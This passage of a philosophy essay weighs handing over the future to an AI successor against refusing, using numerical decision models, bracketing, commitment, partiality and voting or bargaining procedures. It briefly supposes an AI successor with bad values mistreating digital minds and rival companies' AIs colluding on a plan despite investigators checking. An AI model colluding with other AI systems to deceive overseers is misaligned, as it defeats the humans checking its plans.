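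The number of digital minds doesn't show whether handover or refusal would be better for them. Adelstein assumes that AIs are more likely than humans to count the interests of digital minds, but an AI with bad values might treat them worse than any human government would. A larger number of minds makes that possibility more important too. His calculation also won't persuade someone who regards consent as a constraint, because large benefits to others don't override a constraint.

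His point about who counts is harder to dismiss. If a society already contained vast numbers of conscious AIs, it would be hard to explain why only the humans had to agree. But a society that refused handover could also decline to create such AIs, and AIs that are never created are not denied a vote. So his reply is much stronger against permanent human rule over conscious AIs than against a decision not to build them. Giving AIs votes would also require a rule about copies, since a company could otherwise win an election by running enough copies of its AI.

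### Partiality towards humans

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery opposes AI succession because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she thinks the case for succession rules out this sort of preference. She doesn't claim that only biological humans have value, and grants that such a claim would be hard to justify.

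She would accept a great deal of change if the improvement were very gradual and each generation endorsed the next. She is unsure whether she would edit her own genes one by one until she became her own distant descendant, but thinks she might if she could reflect on every step.

Critics can call this preference a bias, and a preference isn't justified just because it is natural. People may also have an inborn urge to hurt their opponents, which most try to resist. The comparison with family is more persuasive, because hardly anyone thinks a mother must treat a stranger's child exactly like her own. But a mother who may spend her savings on her son still may not force another child to work for him. Similarly, partiality might justify not creating AI successors, but it wouldn't justify keeping conscious AIs in servitude so that human descendants could prosper.

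If partiality means giving extra weight to a human future, that weight must be large to settle the base case. A person who multiplied the value of a human future because it belonged to her own kind would need a factor above 2 for refusal to be better than handover at p = 0.8.

Partiality towards one's own kind might instead be permitted but not required. This would change nothing in the base case, where maximality already permits refusal. It would matter if tests raised the range of p to between 0.6 and 0.8, because people could then refuse even though handover was better at every p. Only a duty to favour humans would settle the base case, and Panickssery describes something weaker, a preference that she expects most people to share.

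Adelstein questions what people would preserve by refusing. He expects human values to change dramatically over long periods, and thinks only the ones that spread most efficiently will survive, whether or not they are good. People could prevent this only by fixing their present values for ever, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share theirs. This is a good reply to anyone who favours human descendants because they would think like us. It is less effective against Panickssery, since parents don't usually stop caring about children who come to disagree with them.

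### Bracketing

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose that people set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. They illustrate this with a numerical version of Mogensen's choice between charities. A gift of bed nets is worth 10 to a child it saves from malaria, and a gift to Make-A-Wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 after a gift to Make-A-Wish, but could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 after a gift of nets.

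The gift to Make-A-Wish is then worth 6 in total and the nets are worth anything from −60 to 15, so maximality permits either. But all the uncertainty comes from the effects on future generations. If donors set those aside and count only the effects on the two children, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

Kollin and colleagues wrote about altruistic decisions in general, so this application to AI succession is only an illustration. Suppose the values in the base case divide between the people now alive and everyone who will live later:

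| Group | Handover | Refusal | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 1 | 2 | refusal |
| Everyone in the future | 100p − 1, from 9 to 79 | 38 | depends on p |
| Total | 100p, from 10 to 80 | 40 | depends on p |

Nobody can tell whether handover or refusal is better for the future, so bracketing sets the future aside and compares the options only by how they affect the living. The living are slightly better off with refusal, by a difference of 1, so the society should refuse. Without bracketing, even a bonus of 39 for refusal would not settle the choice.

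Bracketing doesn't always favour refusal. It would select handover if handover were worth 3 to the living, perhaps because the successor would cure their diseases.

It may also be unclear how handover would affect the living. Their prospects depend on whether the successor has good values, though probably much less on whether it is conscious. Suppose handover is worth 4 to them if its values are good and 0 if they are bad, and the credence in good values runs from 0.5 to 0.89. Handover is then worth between 2 and about 3.6 to them. If refusal is worth 1.5, handover is better for them throughout the range. If refusal is worth 3, which option is better for them depends on the credence used, so they have to be set aside too, and nobody remains whose interests could be used to make the choice.

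Kollin and colleagues quote an objection to principles of this kind from the philosopher Brian Hedden. When two options are incomparable for one person, the reasons on each side don't exactly balance. Since "there was no tie to be broken," a slight advantage for someone else needn't decide the choice. The reasons arising from the future's interests in the base case don't exactly balance either, as the effect of small bonuses shows. Kollin and colleagues reply that the objection begs the question because Hedden assumes that unresolved interests still count in the weighing. On the simplest version of bracketing, such interests provide no reason for or against either option.

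In *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, the pseudonymous essayist Impartial Partially (2026) responds to a related worry from Anthony DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors. DiGiovanni still cares about the effects he has set aside, so he doubts that the result is as morally urgent as it would be if those effects had cancelled out. Impartial Partially replies that ordinary uncertainty is similar. If an action saves one life and is equally likely to help or harm an astronomical number of people later, the life saved should decide the matter, even though the later effects will in fact be enormous.

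In that example, however, the later effects have an expected value of exactly zero. In the base case, the effects on the future could favour handover by 41 or refusal by 29, depending on p. A person who ignores differences of that size needs a better reason than not knowing which option they favour.

### How to group the effects

DiGiovanni also objected that people can divide up the effects of an action in many ways, and that different divisions favour different actions. The base case shows how serious this is. Suppose we divide the future into the humans who would live under continued human control and the digital minds that would live under an AI successor:

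| Group | Handover | Refusal | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 1 | 2 | refusal |
| Future humans | 0 | 38 | refusal |
| Future digital minds | 100p − 1, from 9 to 79 | 0 | handover |

The totals are the same as before, but now it is clear which option is better for each group, so there is nobody to set aside. Adding the three groups gives the original range of 10 to 80 for handover against 40 for refusal, so the method no longer gives an answer.

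This method is called bottom-up bracketing because it considers each beneficiary separately before adding up the values. Kollin and colleagues prefer a top-down version, which uses every set of beneficiaries for which the comparison is clear but would become unclear if anyone else were added. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for every such set and better for at least one. In this example, the living and the future humans together do better with refusal, by 40 to 1. The living and the digital minds together do better with handover, which is worth at least 10 to them, while refusal is worth 2. Because the two sets favor different options, the top-down version gives no answer either.

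The two ways of dividing the future reflect different views about whether value belongs to individuals or to regions of space and time. Kollin and colleagues allow either. A region in a distant galaxy might contain humans after refusal and digital minds after handover, and nobody can tell which would be better for the region. If value belongs to regions, people should therefore set the distant future aside and choose based on the effects on those alive now. If it belongs to individuals, each possible future being is better off with the option that gives it a good life, so the conflict returns. Clifton, whom Impartial Partially quotes, expects regions to give much more guidance but admits that they don't seem morally relevant.

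*Impartial Partially* defends individuals as the natural units, since they are the ones whose lives go well or badly. It suggests that someone who never exists may have no complaint about it. On that view, neither the digital minds that refusal would prevent nor the future humans that handover would prevent have a complaint, so the interests of the living again decide the choice. But the paper also treats the prospect of terrible suffering as a reason not to create a person. Someone who held both views would count suffering under an unworthy successor against handover, but would give no weight to the happiness of new minds under a worthy one. That position is controversial in population ethics, and it would tilt the choice towards refusal.

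The two versions of bracketing can also select different options. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 for certain and gives 10 to either Ben or Cara, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara would get nothing from A. Whatever happens, B is worth 20 in total and A only 11. But nobody can tell which option is better for Ben or for Cara, so bottom-up bracketing sets both aside and selects A for Ann's sake. Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up version for this reason. Impartial Partially accepts the result, because Ann is the only person with a settled reason to prefer either option.

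Both versions can rank three or more options in a circle. For example, handover could rank above refusal, refusal above partial handover, and partial handover above handover, because each comparison sets aside different beneficiaries. Kollin and colleagues suggest a rule for such cases, but it permits all three options in a simple circle of three.

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the far future. Some defenders of long-term projects reply that certain events, such as the creation of a benevolent superintelligence, would make the distant future predictable. Kollin and colleagues answer that trying to bring about such events might backfire. This worry is weaker for a society that has already built a successor and is choosing whether to hand over to it. If evidence raised the whole range for p above the threshold, handover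 would be better in total at every p in the range, and top-down bracketing would select it without setting anyone aside.

### Commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people can sometimes create a reason by committing themselves to an option. Suppose you can't rank a career in law against one in philosophy, and a slightly higher salary in law doesn't settle it. Chang would say that the careers may be on a par, which means that neither is better but they aren't equally good. You can then commit yourself to philosophy, and your commitment gives you a new reason to pursue it.

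Committing to an option can give a person a reason to choose it only when her other reasons haven't settled the choice. Otherwise, she could make a bad option reasonable just by committing to it. Commitment is therefore a second-stage reason, and in the base case it could support either handover or refusal. It could also stop a society from beginning a handover and then turning back at a loss.

But Chang's account fits the base case badly. Law and philosophy could be on a par even for someone who knew exactly how each career would turn out, whereas handover and refusal are hard to compare because people know so little about the successor. If the successor is unworthy, handover is worth 0 no matter how firmly people have committed to it. A commitment might improve the outcome, as when a couple work harder at their marriage because they promised to stay together, but that would be an ordinary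 reason to change the probabilities or the values.

It also matters who makes the commitment. A person who commits herself to philosophy mostly shapes her own life, while a government that committed humanity to handover would shape the lives of people who had committed themselves just as firmly to human control. Chang's view doesn't settle whose commitment should count, so the government's commitment would still raise the question of consent.

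With an AI, there may also be nobody to be committed to. In *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*, the legal scholar John Danaher asks how people should treat artificial beings when it's unclear whether those beings have minds. He accepts a common rule that compares the good and bad effects of wrongly including a being with those of wrongly excluding it. But he doubts many writers' assumption that the rule clearly favours inclusion.

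They reason that cruelty to a being with moral status is much worse than wasted kindness to a machine. Danaher replies that people may have only so much concern to give. He cites a study of about 1,000 US residents in which those who favoured humans and those who favoured nature assigned the same total amount of moral worth. About a third of participants placed animals or parts of nature ahead of marginalised humans. If AIs also gained concern at the expense of vulnerable people, wrongly including AIs could harm those people. Developers could avoid the opposite mistake, wrongly excluding AIs, by not building ones whose moral status is in doubt. Danaher doesn't put much weight on a single study, particularly one without a representative sample.

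Danaher leans slightly the other way on friendship, finding "no decisive asymmetry" but a marginal case for being open to AI friends. An AI friend might take the place of a human one, since by one well-known estimate people can maintain only about 150 friendships. The company behind it might also use it to spy on its owner. But lonely people have plenty of room for more friends and could benefit a great deal. Danaher sees that his two conclusions conflict, because an AI good enough to be a close friend might well have moral status, and he isn't sure how to weigh them against each other. He accepts some bias towards humans because they certainly have moral worth, while AIs only possibly do.

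His rule doesn't settle the base case, because comparing the 40 lost by handing over to an unworthy successor with the 60 lost by refusing a worthy one gives the same threshold of 0.4. Danaher's bias towards humans would favour refusal, but p already allows for the possibility that the successor isn't conscious, so lowering the value of handover for the same reason would count that doubt twice.

### Votes, lotteries and bargaining

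People who can't agree on a reason might still agree on a procedure. Imagine a population in which everyone accepts the values in the base case and each person has a precise credence, with the credences spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.8. Some possible procedures would give these results:

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | handover, by about 57% to 43% |
| Vote in which handover needs two thirds | refusal |
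| Fair coin | handover with probability 1/2 |
| One person, drawn at random, decides | handover with probability 4/7 |
| Bargaining, with refusal if talks fail | refusal |
| Bargaining, with handover if talks fail | handover |

About 57% of the voters have a credence above 0.4, so handover wins a simple majority. But a vote doesn't measure how much people expect to gain or lose. Suppose three voters have credences of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. Handover wins by two votes to one, although its supporters each expect a gain of 5 and its opponent expects a loss of 30.

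Impartial Partially describes several ways to give people equal consideration when their interests conflict. Each person could have an equal vote, equal power to block any requirement to favour the other side, or equal influence on a lottery. If everyone in this population could block such a requirement, both options would remain permissible, as they already are under maximality.

A lottery can also even out people's complaints. The most pessimistic person has a complaint of 30 against handover, and the most optimistic has a complaint of 40 against refusal. If the chance of handover is 4/7, each expects to lose about 17 compared with getting her own way.

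Lotteries make the most sense when people have competing claims to something, such as a single place in a lifeboat. The people in this example want the same outcomes and disagree only about how likely the successor is to be worthy. They are like engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is safe, who wouldn't normally draw lots to decide whether to open it.

The outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose a pessimist with a credence of 0.1 negotiates with an optimist whose credence is 0.8, and they can agree on any probability x of handover. The pessimist values an agreement at 40 − 30x and the optimist values it at 40 + 40x. The pessimist therefore rejects any x above 0 if failure means refusal, and the optimist rejects any x below 1 if it means handover.

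Now suppose that failing to agree leads to a conflict worth 0 to both. One standard solution, John Nash's, is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. Here that product is (40 − 30x)(40 + 40x), which is largest when x = 1/6. The pessimist then expects 35 and the optimist about 46.7. The same people with the same beliefs would therefore agree on a probability of 0, 1/6 or 1, depending only on what happens without an agreement.

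They might instead look for a new arrangement that both prefer to refusal. But expected value is linear in p, so any arrangement with a higher expected value than refusal at both 0.1 and 0.8 also has a higher one at every p in between. Maximality would then rule out refusal without any bargaining.

Adelstein thinks people with rival moral views might agree to let AIs decide the future, because each side would expect the AIs to prove it right. That could work if they all trusted the AIs' judgement, but the pessimist in this example doesn't. He also suggests that governments could require the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before handing over power, with investigators checking for collusion. The AIs' agreement would be less reassuring if similar training had given them the same faults.

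If there are no moral facts, he wants a compromise that would work like a parliament of moral theories. For example, if half of humanity would accept totalism after ideal reflection, totalists would hold half the seats. A successor could use its power fairly this way, but people would still have to decide whether to give it that power.

Choosing a procedure can reopen the dispute, because people can often predict the result. Optimists would ask for a simple majority, while pessimists would ask for a two-thirds rule or insist on refusal if talks fail. A vote on the voting rule would have the same problem. People might avoid this problem by choosing a procedure long before they know which side it will favour, or by using one they already accept. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for major changes, and applying that rule here would favour refusal. But a supporter of handover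 could fairly ask why a decision to permanently exclude digital minds from power shouldn't need two thirds as well.

People would also have to decide whether AIs could vote. If only conscious beings should vote, people would need to know which AIs were conscious before they could hold the vote.
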